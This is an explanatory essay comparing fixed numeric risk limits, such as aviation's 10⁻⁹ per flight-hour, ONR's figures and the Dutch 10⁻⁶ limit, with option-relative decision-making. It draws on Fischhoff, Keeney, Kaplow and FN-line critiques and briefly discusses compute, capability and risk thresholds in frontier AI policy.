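# Fixed numeric risk thresholds: the case for them, the case against, and their use for frontier AI

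## What is a fixed risk threshold, and what is the alternative to it?

A fixed numeric risk threshold, or fixed limit, is a number that a regulator sets in advance as the highest risk it will accept, whatever the benefits or alternatives in a particular case. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical works have used such numbers for decades, and governments and companies are now debating whether to use them for the most capable AI models. The alternative, which can lead to a different decision, is to compare the available options, with all their consequences, and choose the best.

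Suppose a company applies to build an ammonia plant beside a town. Its engineers estimate that the most exposed neighbour would have a three in a million chance per year of being killed by an accident at the plant, and the legal limit is one in a million. An official who applies the limit refuses the licence or has the company redesign the plant until the estimate is below the limit. The official does not consider what the ammonia is for, or where farmers will get it if nobody builds the plant.

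An official who compares options has to ask what would happen without the plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the region would otherwise bring in its ammonia by rail. The plant would expose 2,000 neighbours to an average risk of one in a million per year, or 0.002 expected deaths a year. The trains would expose 50,000 people to a risk of only one in five million each, but that is 0.01 expected deaths a year, five times as many. The plant is therefore safer for the population as a whole. A fixed limit of one in a million per person would still forbid the plant, because some neighbours would bear more than that, and allow the trains, because nobody along the line would. The official might also reject a plant that comfortably meets the limit, for instance because a safer process costs almost the same.

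Authorities often want elements of both approaches. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* describes a 1989 Danish study that recommended a limit of one in a million per year for the neighbour most at risk from a hazardous plant. The study also recommended that planners check before construction whether a less dangerous process could replace the proposed one, and it required the plant's benefits to society to exceed its risk. The agency did not pursue the last requirement because it considered weighing lives, the environment and money against each other difficult and uncertain.

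### The basic terms

Risk means the probability of a harm taken together with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the word in this sense. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, considers both, and allows failures with worse effects to occur less often. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that causes passengers distress and perhaps injuries may occur about once in 100,000 flight-hours. A failure that seriously injures or kills a small number of people may occur about once in ten million flight-hours, and one that kills several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, about once in a billion.

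The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, defines a hazard as anything with the potential to cause harm and a risk as the chance that the harm arises. A full ammonia tank is the same hazard whether it has one safety valve or three, but the risk is lower with three.

Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills one specified person, who is often the most exposed and may be hypothetical. ONR normally calculates the risk to a hypothetical person who lives on the site boundary, or whose habits bring the highest exposure to radiation. Societal risk concerns accidents that kill many people at once, and regulators usually set separate figures for it. The Danish study's societal limit required an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times rarer.

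People have to estimate a probability as small as one in a million from failure records, models and expert opinion, because they cannot measure it directly. A threshold therefore limits the estimated risk, and the same number is stricter or laxer depending on how cautious the estimators are. ONR asks for realistic "best estimates" when inspectors compare a plant with ONR's risk figures, because the framework behind those figures rests on data from actual industries. A deliberately pessimistic calculation would hold the plant to a stricter limit than the stated one.

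The number comes from a judgement about values. DNV's *Risk criteria* (2017), an overview by a risk consultancy, says that technical advice can guide the choice of number but cannot determine it.

Option-relative acceptability is the view that only options can be acceptable, and that people should judge each one by comparing all its consequences with those of the available alternatives. On this view, the question "Is a risk of three in a million acceptable?" has no answer until someone names the alternatives.

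### How to read a figure such as 10⁻⁶ per year

A risk of 10⁻⁶ is one in a million, and 10⁻⁴ is one in ten thousand. If all 100,000 people in a town faced a 10⁻⁶ risk of death per year, the expected toll would be 100,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.1 deaths a year, or one every ten years on average. At 10⁻⁴ per year, it would be ten deaths a year. These figures are upper bounds, because a limit of this kind applies to the most exposed person, and most of the town will face much less risk.

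Over a 70-year lifetime, a risk of 10⁻⁶ per year adds up to about one chance in 14,000, and 10⁻⁴ per year to about one in 140. The Danish study justified its limit by comparing it with other dangers. Even for children of about 10 to 15, who rarely die, a risk of 10⁻⁶ per year would add no more than one per cent to their existing risk of death.

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency explains that an accident frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year means one accident in 10,000 years at a single plant, or one a year among 10,000 similar plants, and that the accident could come at any time. People often misread "once in 10,000 years" to mean that no accident will happen for a long time. They also often confuse the frequency of an accident with the risk to a person, which depends on how likely the accident is to kill that person as well. If an accident has a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year and would kill a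 particular neighbour one time in a hundred, because the wind usually blows the other way, that neighbour's individual risk is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per year.

Aviation's figure of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) is per flight-hour and covers a single type of failure, so it isn't necessarily a thousand times stricter than a limit of 10⁻⁶ per year. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure comes from an objective of less than one accident in ten million flight-hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) for all of an aircraft's systems together, divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. A passenger who flies 100 hours a year on aircraft whose systems only just meet that objective has a 100 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁵ chance per year of being aboard when a system failure causes a fatal accident. That is ten times the figure that the Danish study recommended for the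 neighbour of a chemical plant.

### Three limits and their legal force

The three best-known figures differ considerably in how binding they are. In aviation the figure is 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for each catastrophic failure condition, and it has no legal force. The binding text is a section of the US airworthiness regulations, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised with effect from 26 September 2024. It requires that any catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one. The regulations also explain "extremely improbable" in words, as a condition that nobody expects to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. The number appears only in the accompanying guidance, as one accepted way to show compliance, and manufacturers may propose another. A calculation that meets the figure is evidence of compliance but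 may not be sufficient, and the FAA accepts a result up to three times higher as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, calls a risk to a member of the public unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ per year. Both figures appear in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft released for consultation in July 2026, and both go back to a framework that Britain's Health and Safety Executive developed between 1992 and 2001. ONR says its risk framework has "no legal status". Operators do have a binding duty to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and it applies above, between and below the two figures. An old plant may keep running above an upper figure if its operator shows that no practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to bring the risk down. The only numeric limits that are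 law are certain limits on radiation dose, which Parliament's regulations set separately.

Dutch law goes further and sets a binding limit of 10⁻⁶ per year at homes, schools and hospitals near hazardous plants. The limit applies to a place, and is the yearly probability that an accident at the plant would kill a person who stayed there, unprotected, all year. Of the three examples, this comes closest to a fixed limit in the full sense. The other two are famous numbers that serve as guidance for the people who judge the risk.

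### Limits, triggers and goals

A limit rules out any option whose risk exceeds it, whatever the benefits. For example, if the calculated risk at a planned housing estate exceeds the Dutch limit, the authority may not allow the houses, even if the town badly needs them.

A trigger, such as ONR's lower figure, only brings closer scrutiny. Until now ONR has called these figures "basic safety objectives", a name that makes them easy to mistake for targets. The 2026 draft renames them "regulatory focus levels". In its consultation document, ONR (2026) explains that the values show inspectors where to direct their attention and are not targets for operators. Below the level, inspectors check that the estimate is credible and seek no further improvements. The same draft raises the corresponding level for radiation dose to people off the site from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. This fivefold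 increase changes what inspectors look at but not the operator's legal duty, whereas the same increase in a limit would permit things that the law used to forbid.

A goal guides the people who write requirements but does not determine the decision in any single case. Koessler and colleagues give the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses numerical safety goals when it judges whether nuclear power plants in general need new requirements.

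The objection that a fixed number leaves out benefits and alternatives applies fully to a limit. It applies much less to a trigger, because crossing a trigger leads to further scrutiny, which can cover everything the number left out.

### Rules and open-ended tests

Lawyers draw another distinction, between a rule and an open-ended test. A rule has its content settled before anyone acts: a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is one. With an open-ended test, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, officials or courts work out the content case by case. (The lawyers' own word for such a test is "standard", which in engineering means something quite different.)

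British safety law has long used an open-ended test of what is "reasonably practicable", under which an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to consider in deciding when a cost is grossly disproportionate, and ONR has no formula of its own. It judges each case individually. For high risks it starts from a factor of ten, which it took from evidence at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. By that factor, an operator facing a high risk should install a measure that averts £1 million worth of harm unless it costs more than about £10 million. Accumulated guidance on good practice further limits the room for judgement, so the test is less open-ended than its wording suggests.

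A fixed limit is only one kind of rule. A regulator could instead require every measure that costs less than a set sum per death averted. That rule would be settled in advance, but applying it would still involve comparing options. DNV lists such cost-benefit criteria among the numbers in common use, and notes that they do not directly evaluate the size of a risk. Conversely, a law against "unacceptable danger" is open-ended and need not involve comparing options. Some arguments for fixed limits are therefore arguments for rules in general, and could also support a rule that requires comparing options.

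### Risk, capability and compute thresholds in AI policy

In policy for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable in existence, "threshold" can refer to three different measures. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on the providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give usable instructions for obtaining a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold states a probability and a harm. Koessler and colleagues, for instance, suggest a cap on how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to harm, while risk is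 what matters but is very hard to estimate. Capability is in between on both counts. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework, however, used the term "risk thresholds" for levels of capability, with no probabilities attached. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that several experts at a discussion during the AI Action Summit raised the difficulty of converting one measure into another.

Defenders of fixed limits argue that a regulator who commits to a number in advance will do better over the long run, and treat people more fairly, than one who weighs each case individually. Critics reply that people always choose among options, so a limit set without considering benefits and alternatives will sometimes rule out the best option and allow a worse one.

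## Why do decision theorists say that no level of risk is acceptable in itself?

*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) concluded that "no single all-purpose number" expresses the risk that a society finds acceptable. The report, on how a society can decide whether a hazard is acceptable, was written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which was trying to settle how safe nuclear power plants should be. Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, psychologists who studied how people judge risk, wrote it with Ralph Keeney and Stephen Derby, who were decision analysts. Decision analysts calculate which of several options best serves someone's aims. The same five published a book, *Acceptable Risk*, in 1981.

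### People accept options

The argument starts from the observation that people accept a risk by choosing a course of action that carries it. Fischhoff (1994), in an article also called *Acceptable Risk*, uses driving as an example. People decide to drive somewhere although they know that driving is dangerous. On the way, they may accept more danger by overtaking a slow car to save time. They may also reduce the danger by putting off the trip home until well after the bars have closed, if they don't much mind waiting. They can make all these choices sensibly without a fixed level of danger in mind.

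A course of action has consequences besides its risk, such as money, time, comfort or the removal of another danger. People have to accept or reject these together with the risk, and whether they should accept depends on the alternatives. Doctors would prescribe a drug that killed one patient in a thousand if it cured a disease that would otherwise kill one in ten. If a second drug cured the disease equally well and killed only one patient in a million, they would stop prescribing the first, even though its risk had not changed.

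The risk of the chosen option is therefore acceptable only as part of that option, in that particular choice. Two people with the same options can also reasonably choose differently if their values or beliefs differ. Derby and Keeney (1981), in *Risk Analysis*, say that a responsible decision about risk must address the alternatives, the objectives, the uncertainty and the values. Someone who sets a limit such as 10⁻⁵ per year may consider all four at the time, but cannot know what the alternatives will be in a case that comes up ten years later.

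The Danish study of 1989 justified its limit by comparison with the dangers that children already face, which comes close to inferring an acceptable level of risk from the risks people put up with. Fischhoff objects to that inference because people who put up with a risk may not know about it, or may have no way of complaining. They may also accept it for the sake of some benefit, and a regulator who allowed the same level of risk without the benefit would misread them.

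Surveys suggest that people do not apply one acceptable level of risk to everything. Fischhoff, Slovic and others found in the late 1970s that laypeople want more safety from technologies whose risks are unfamiliar, arouse dread or seem poorly understood by science. Cole and Withey reviewed this research in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* (1981) and doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold, because societies usually decide about a proposed activity, including its benefits and less tangible effects, rather than about risk alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency reached a similar view in 1988, when it surveyed existing limits in response to a court case on vinyl chloride and found no fixed level that was acceptable in all cases.

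The surveys show only what people want. Fischhoff recognises that a regulator might still decide that people's dread of a technology is no reason to hold it to a stricter requirement. The core of the argument does not depend on whether dread should count, because even someone who cared only about the number of deaths would need to know the alternatives.

People may also object to how a decision was made. Fischhoff says that they legitimately care about this as much as about the outcome, and cites, among other works, Harry Otway and Detlof von Winterfeldt's *Beyond Acceptable Risk* (1982), on the social acceptability of technologies. A plant with a tiny risk can still meet fierce opposition if its owner chose the site in secret, and reducing the risk further would not address that objection.

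### Two plants and one limit

Suppose a regulator limits each person's risk of death from a new plant to 10⁻⁵ per year but lets older plants run under their old permits. One old plant exposes 100,000 people to a risk of 8 × 10⁻⁵ each, or 8 expected deaths a year. Its owner offers to replace it with a new plant that would expose the same people to 2 × 10⁻⁵ each, or 2 expected deaths a year. The regulator refuses permission because the new plant's risk is twice the limit. The old plant keeps running, with six more expected deaths a year than the new one would cause.

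Another 100,000 people live around a newer plant, where each person's annual risk of death from the plant is 9 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.9 expected deaths a year in total. A cheap repair would reduce the risk to 10⁻⁶, or 0.1 expected deaths a year. Because the plant is already within the limit, the owner doesn't have to make the repair, and the region fails to prevent a further 0.8 expected deaths a year.

No single limit gives the right answer in both cases. It would have to be at least 2 × 10⁻⁵ to allow the replacement plant and below 9 × 10⁻⁶ to require the repair. The replacement is a good idea because the old plant is four times as dangerous, and the newer plant is unsatisfactory because a cheap repair is available. Neither fact can be learned from the risk of the plant under review alone.

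A defender of fixed limits could answer that the regulator should apply the limit to old plants as well and close the one at 8 × 10⁻⁵. That would save eight lives a year if the region could do without the plant's product or get it from somewhere safer. But the regulator would have to study the alternatives to find out, and a fixed limit is supposed to make that unnecessary. The regulator could also secure the repair by adding a duty, like the British one, to make every reasonably practicable improvement. That would work, but only by comparing the plant as it is with the plant after the repair.

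The same kind of loss can occur inside one company, because money for safety is limited. PTIL/PSA, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, has pointed out that spending to meet a fixed criterion can lead to cuts in other safety investments and reduce safety overall. An operator might spend its whole safety budget on bringing one platform from just above the limit to just below it, when the same money would have prevented more deaths on its other platforms.

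### How a fixed limit can reverse a preference

Another objection is that fixed limits lead to inconsistent choices. This objection draws on expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice under uncertainty. In this theory, each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is. The rational choice is the option with the highest sum of utilities, each weighted by its outcome's probability.

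One of the theory's assumptions is the independence axiom, which Gustafsson defines in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*. Under this axiom, anyone who prefers X to Y must also prefer a lottery between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z, if Z has the same probability in both. For example, someone who would rather go to Rome than to Oslo should prefer a ticket with a half chance of Rome and a half chance of staying at home to a ticket with a half chance of Oslo and a half chance of staying at home. The tickets are equally good if the person ends up staying at home, and the first is better if the person travels.

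*On the consistency of risk acceptance criteria with normative theories for decision-making* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2008) shows that decisions based on fixed risk criteria can violate this axiom. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an authority rejects any project with more than a 1% chance of a fatal accident. Project A has a 0.8% chance, and project B has a 0.2% chance but smaller benefits. Both pass, and the authority chooses A for its larger benefits.

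Now suppose there is a 50% chance that, before work begins, events will force the authority to switch to a third project, Z, with a risk of 1.5%. If the authority plans on A, the overall risk is ½ × 0.8% + ½ × 1.5% = 1.15%. If it plans on B, the overall risk is ½ × 0.2% + ½ × 1.5% = 0.85%.

| Project | Risk on its own | Risk when mixed half and half with Z |
|---|---|---|
| A (larger benefits) | 0.8%: passes, and the authority chooses it | 1.15%: fails |
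| B (smaller benefits) | 0.2%: passes | 0.85%: passes, and the authority chooses it |

The authority now has to choose B, although A and B are the same as before. If Z happens, the choice between A and B makes no difference. If Z does not happen, the authority has B but prefers A, and it will want to switch as soon as it learns that the danger of Z has passed.

Mixing in a very safe prospect can also cause a reversal, so the problem doesn't depend on including a project like Z that is itself over the limit. A project with a risk of 1.5% fails on its own, and the authority has to choose B. If each is mixed half and half with a prospect whose risk is 0.1%, the mixture with the riskier project has a risk of 0.8% and passes. If its benefits are larger, the authority will now prefer it to the mixture with B.

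Such mixtures are common in practice because most risk estimates average over things that nobody knows yet. For instance, a tunnel design might be over the limit if the rock is bad and well under it if the rock is good, and so pass on average. Whether it passes could then depend on whether the regulator applies the limit before or after the test drilling.

How much this matters depends partly on whether one accepts the independence axiom, which is controversial. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay, argues that people can drop it without becoming irrational or open to exploitation, and notes that several well-known alternatives to expected utility theory relax it. One of these, rank-dependent utility theory, lets people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. It requires independence only among prospects that rank the possible circumstances in the same order from worst to best. Abrahamsen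 and Aven show that fixed criteria can violate even this weaker requirement, so adopting that theory does not solve the problem for defenders of fixed limits.

However, this result is about consistency and doesn't measure how much harm an inconsistent choice does. In the example with Z, the authority gives up some benefits for a lower risk, which some regulators would accept. The two-plant example is a stronger objection to fixed limits because more people die, and the limit is meant to protect lives.

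### Lines that limit large accidents

Regulators who are especially concerned about large accidents often draw the limit as a line on a chart of F(n), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill n or more people. Engineers call this limit an FN-line. A plant passes if its F(n) curve is on or below the line at every point. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that these lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions.

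They can be unreasonable because the verdict depends only on the point where the plant's curve is highest relative to the line. *F-N Criterion lines*, a set of slides by the engineering consultant Høj, gives an example with a line at F = 0.01/n. A plant that can have only one kind of accident, and whose curve just touches this line, causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. The accident might kill one person once in a hundred years, or ten people once in a thousand years. If a second plant's curve touches the line at every number of deaths from 1 to 1,000, its expected deaths are 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075 a year. Both plants are exactly at the limit, but the second kills about 7.5 times as many people on average.

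The inconsistency appears when a regulator assesses two systems together. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) uses a line at F = 1/n, which is far too lax for real use but keeps the arithmetic simple. One system has an accident every ten years that kills 10 people and the other has one every hundred years that kills 100, so each is exactly at the limit.

For the pair, the regulator adds the two limits and gets 2/n. Two systems that are each exactly at their own limit should then be exactly at the combined limit. But the pair has accidents that kill 10 or more people 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 times a year, and the limit for those is 2/10 = 0.2. It has accidents that kill 100 or more 0.01 times a year, and the limit for those is 0.02. The pair therefore reaches at most 55% of its limit, although it kills exactly as many people as the two systems do separately.

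If both accidents happened 50% more often, each system would exceed its own limit by 50%, but together they would pass, at 82.5% of the joint limit. An owner with two failing plants might therefore get them approved by submitting them as one.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimising the average harm from accidents instead. Average harms add up when systems are combined, so this approach avoids the inconsistency. A fixed limit on the average number of deaths per year would also avoid it, so the objection about combining systems applies to only one kind of fixed limit. However, a limit on average deaths could still block the safer replacement plant.

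The slope of an FN-line also involves a value judgement. The Danish limit has a slope of 2, which means that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. According to TU Delft's textbook chapter *Safety Standards*, people justify such slopes by the public's particular aversion to disasters that kill many at once.

Høj calculates what this implies in money. If an accident that kills one person counts as a loss of 7 million Swiss francs, an accident that kills 100 would count as 700 million if every death weighed the same. With a slope of 2, it would count as 70 billion. With a slope of 3, an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as 7,000 trillion francs, while the whole world produces less than 100 trillion a year. Large accidents may well do extra harm, for instance by forcing an industry to shut down. Høj recommends that analysts estimate such effects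 directly instead of using the slope to account for them.

### A test for every person affected

Fischhoff writes that no reasonable person would want a rigid level of acceptable risk to govern their own life, or want the government to apply one on their behalf. He also rejects the obvious alternative, which is to add up the benefits and harms of each option and choose the one with the best total. He thinks a good total can hide serious injustice, for example when a large area sends its hazardous waste to a landfill and the few people who live next to it bear the risk.

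Economists often defend the use of totals by saying that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, though under the usual version of this principle the winners do not have to pay. Fischhoff suspects that the same people would lose again and again. He therefore proposes that a technology's risk is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society.

A limit on individual risk also protects the people who are most exposed, but it doesn't depend on the benefits they receive. Fischhoff compares a middle-aged worker who chooses to live by the factory gate for the cheap housing and short commute with a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory opened next door. A fixed limit would be the same for both. Under his proposal, the worker's benefits might well outweigh the risk, while the child might be owed something more.

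Fischhoff suggests that a sample of citizens, rather like a jury, work through the issues and help to draw up general rules. He does not suggest asking everyone for consent, because there are too many technologies for people to study and anyone with a veto could hold out for more money. The rules would set out which risks are so small that nobody needs compensation, what benefits make up for larger ones, and when to make exceptions, such as extra compensation in poor communities. They would reflect the values of people with reasonable, not extreme, attitudes to risk. Experts would then estimate each technology's effects and apply the rules.

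The proposal gives better results than the fixed limit for the two plants. The replacement plant would stand on the same site as the old one and cut everyone's risk by three quarters, so it passes easily if nothing else changes. If it were built beside another town, total deaths would still fall by six a year, but the people living there would face a new risk. The owner would then have to make sure they benefited enough, through jobs, lower taxes or direct payments. The plant would pass a simple comparison of totals even without these benefits.

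Fischhoff's definition handles the plant that needs a cheap repair less well. The plant's benefits might outweigh its risks for everyone even without the repair, and the definition does not require comparing the plant with a better version of it. Fischhoff therefore proposes a further rule that would require any extra safety measure below a set cost, such as $1,000 per person-rem avoided. A person-rem is a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone who receives it.

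The proposal requires a lot of information, including estimates of each group's gains and losses. It could also delay a technology that would save many lives if one small group had not been compensated. Fischhoff softens this by treating the result as a presumption. If a technology failed, its supporters would have to offer the affected people a better deal or show why it deserved an exception.

Fischhoff opposes a fixed level of acceptable risk because he objects to rules that consider only risk. He still wants to settle questions of value in advance, so that officials can apply the rules routinely and companies can predict the result. He analysed how general standards are set in a separate 1984 article.

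### Would officials choose better without a limit?

*Thoughts on the Establishment of Standards* (Keeney, 1974) had examined how far the argument holds before Keeney worked on the 1980 report. The paper uses "standards" to mean fixed limits on quantities such as radiation. A limit removes some options, and the best of those left cannot be better than the best of them all. So if decision-makers know the consequences of every option and choose according to society's preferences, a limit cannot improve their decision, and it will make the decision worse whenever it rules out the best option.

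Decision-makers often have preferences of their own, however, and Keeney says that this is why limits are needed. Suppose that a nuclear plant could be designed to expose the surrounding population to 10, 40 or 100 person-rems a year, and that cleaner designs cost more. Society would do best with 40, because the step from 40 to 10 would make electricity too expensive. The operator cares more about cost and would choose 100. A limit of 40 makes the operator choose the design that is best for society. A limit of 10, which environmental campaigners might prefer, forces a choice that is worse for society than 40, despite the lower radiation. (The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is Keeney's.)

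A limit can therefore improve decisions if whoever sets it knows roughly where the best option lies. Keeney warns that authorities who set limits on radiation and cost without looking at the available designs may find that no design meets both. He also suggests a rule for comparing options, in which the law fixes how much extra cost is worth paying for a given reduction in radiation, and operators must choose their designs accordingly. This rule would still rely on honest estimates of cost and radiation, many of which would presumably come from the operator.

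It also matters who sets the number. Norway's petroleum regulations made each operator responsible for setting its own risk acceptance criteria. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) use expected utility theory to argue that criteria written by the industry would not generally serve society as a whole, and that the authorities should write any such criteria. So although they showed that fixed criteria can be inconsistent, they did not conclude that companies should judge risk for themselves.

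The 1980 report was cautious about the alternatives to a fixed number. Fischhoff and colleagues examined three approaches: leaving the decision to technical experts, looking for guidance in past decisions, and calculating the best option with formal analysis. They rated each on seven objectives, including logical soundness, practicality, political acceptability and whether people could learn from the results. They found that none of the three reliably identified the best option and that each tended to favour particular interests.

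They also found that the decision often depends on how the problem is defined, including which options anyone considers. The replacement plant in the example looks excellent compared with the old one. But suppose a third design would expose the same 100,000 people to a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁶ each, or 0.5 expected deaths a year. Approving the replacement would then mean 1.5 more expected deaths a year than choosing the third design. If that design is more expensive, the company has little reason to mention it, and an official who compares only the options in the application won't learn that it exists.

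The argument against fixed limits shows that someone who compared all the options well would do at least as well as someone bound by a limit, but it doesn't show how well real officials and companies compare them. Norway's experience gives some reason to doubt that they do it well. The main alternative to fixed criteria there is the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, which the regulator, PTIL/PSA, reports is difficult to make work as intended because it depends on somebody having the drive to look for good safety measures. In practice, the regulator says, people often turn to cost-benefit analysis and calculations of expected present value, and their attention moves from protection towards development and growth. This is the regulator's judgement, and it gives no measurements of how often this happens. The regulator, now called Havtil, has not simply returned to fixed limits.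 Its *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria* sets out four ways of using such criteria, ranging from regulations that leave more to the companies to more extensive legal requirements.

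## What do predictability and low cost buy?

Critics of fixed limits accept that a known number is useful. Fischhoff rejected a single acceptable level of risk, but he began his article by listing the benefits such a level would offer. Designers and operators would have a clear target. The regulator would settle the political and ethical questions once, when it set the level, and its technical staff could then check compliance mechanically. The public could judge how well the regulator was protecting it without understanding how the risk arises.

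These benefits come from settling and publishing the number. A limit of 10⁻⁵ per year would provide them as well as one of 10⁻⁶, so they don't help a regulator choose the number. The regulator also has to weigh them against the cases in which a limit rules out the best option.

Fischhoff's earlier article, *Setting Standards* (1984), names three conditions that safety standards, meaning general requirements fixed in advance, must meet to be effective. First, setting a general requirement must be better than deciding case by case, which it may not be if the cases are few or have little in common. Second, someone must be able to justify a general philosophy of safety that balances risk against other factors. An agency would fail this condition if it copied its limit from another industry without asking whether the benefits were comparable. Third, the written requirement must carry out the philosophy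 faithfully. An agency would fail this condition if it wanted to protect the most exposed neighbour but wrote a limit on the average risk across the town. Fischhoff adds that standards often fall short of their aims in practice, and that seemingly technical details of drafting can affect how well they work.

Cost and predictability bear mainly on the first condition.

### When a rule costs less than judging each case

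*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and open-ended tests (the "standards" of the title). Rules are usually more expensive to create, because lawmakers have to work out their content in advance. Open-ended tests are usually more expensive to use, because people have to work out what the test means for something they are planning, often with paid advice, and an official or court has to work it out again when judging what they did. A rule is therefore a better investment when many similar cases will arise, because lawmakers write it only once.

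Let F be the cost of writing the law, c the cost of applying it to one case, and e the expected cost of errors per case, such as forbidding a plant that the region would be better off with. The subscript r stands for the rule and s for the open-ended test. Over n cases, the rule costs F_r + n(c_r + e_r) and the test costs F_s + n(c_s + e_s). The rule is cheaper if

n[(c_s + e_s) − (c_r + e_r)] > F_r − F_s.

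Suppose the rule costs 50 to write and the test costs 5. Each case costs 3 under the test (2 to apply it and 1 from errors) and 2.2 under the rule (0.2 to apply it and 2 from errors), so the rule saves 0.8 per case. It costs 45 more to write, and 45 / 0.8 = 56.25, so the rule is cheaper overall from the 57th case.

The result depends heavily on the cost of errors. If the rule's errors cost 2.5 per case, the rule becomes cheaper only from the 151st case. If they cost 2.8 or more, it never becomes cheaper. The number of cases also varies widely. A regulator may deal with thousands of similar boilers but only a handful of reactors or frontier AI models.

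A limit on risk is also more expensive to apply than most rules. A police officer can read a car's speed off a device, but somebody has to estimate the risk of a chemical plant. An official who compares options needs that estimate too, so the limit saves only the work of studying benefits and alternatives. Suppose the open-ended test costs 2 to apply, and estimating the risk accounts for 1 of that. Applying the limit then costs at least 1, which brings its total to 3 or more per case. The saving disappears, so the limit never recovers the cost of writing it.

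### Designing a plant before the regulator decides

Kaplow's other main point is that people are more likely to act as the law intends if they can find out cheaply how a rule applies to their plans than if they face a test whose content is decided only after they have acted.

Predictability matters most when changes are expensive to make later. Suppose a company is designing a plant and thinks the regulator is equally likely to limit the nearest neighbour's risk to 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ per year. The extra protection needed for 10⁻⁶ costs £10 million if built in from the start and £30 million if added to a finished plant. If the company knew the limit, it would spend either £10 million or nothing, which is £5 million on average. If it doesn't know, it can spend £10 million now, or wait and face an even chance of paying £30 million, which is £15 million on average. It will spend the £10 million, so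 not knowing costs it £5 million on average. If adding the protection later cost only £12 million, the company would wait and spend £6 million on average, so not knowing would cost it £1 million.

The £5 million makes the neighbours safer even if the regulator would have accepted 10⁻⁵. But the company might have bought more safety by spending the money elsewhere, or it might decide not to build at all. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law article that opposes most new legislation aimed at particular technologies, describes a similar tendency among companies' compliance officers, who may recommend more than the law requires because they could personally suffer if something went wrong.

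Even without a fixed limit, a regulator can reduce the uncertainty by ruling on a design before construction starts. The company then risks only the cost of the design, although a refusal may still set it back by years.

A published risk limit is also less useful if the company cannot predict the estimate that the regulator will compare with it. *The Logic of Standard-Setting* (Majone, 1983) describes how toxicologists find a "virtually safe" dose, one whose risk is below a set figure such as one in a million. They test high doses, fit a curve to the results and extend it down to doses too low to test. Different curves can fit the same results but diverge at low doses. According to an advisory committee that Majone cites, the choice of curve can change the virtually safe dose by a factor of more than 100,000. A manufacturer that knows the risk limit therefore still has little idea what dose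 the regulator will allow unless it also knows which curve will be used.

### Charges of arbitrariness

Companies and campaigners also notice when agencies treat similar risks differently. In the United States in the 1980s, several agencies could regulate the same chemical under different laws, and residents, workers and consumers could get different levels of protection. In *Use of Comparative Risk Methods in Regulatory and Common Law* (1987), Baram wrote that such variation creates an "aura of arbitrariness" and probably encourages court challenges. Baram recommended that agencies adopt a formal general policy on which risks are significant and which are too small to regulate.

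In 1980, in one of the best-known challenges, the Supreme Court struck down a stricter workplace limit on benzene, a solvent that causes cancer. The Court ruled that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had not shown that the risk under the existing limit was significant. It left agencies to define "significant" numerically.

A numeric threshold does not prevent lawsuits, however, because opponents can instead challenge whether the agency is allowed to use one at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to approve two colour additives because their cancer risk was trivial. A federal appeals court overruled it in 1987 because the law on colour additives made no exception for trivial risks.

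### How consistent were US agencies without a shared number?

A common limit is very useful if officials who decide case by case are erratic. Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, looked for patterns in 132 US federal decisions about substances that cause cancer. They used official notices and supporting documents, and included decisions for which the agency had estimated the risk before it acted. Most of these estimates were deliberately pessimistic, but they took them at face value because they wanted to know how officials responded to the figures they had.

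Their main measure was the most exposed person's chance of developing cancer from a lifetime of exposure. This differs from a yearly risk of death, since a lifetime risk of one in a million is about one in 70 million per year.

Agencies regulated every substance with a lifetime cancer risk above four in a thousand. Except in one FDA decision, they never acted on a risk that was already below one in a million. The pattern became clearer when Travis and colleagues also considered how many cancers each substance might cause in the exposed population.

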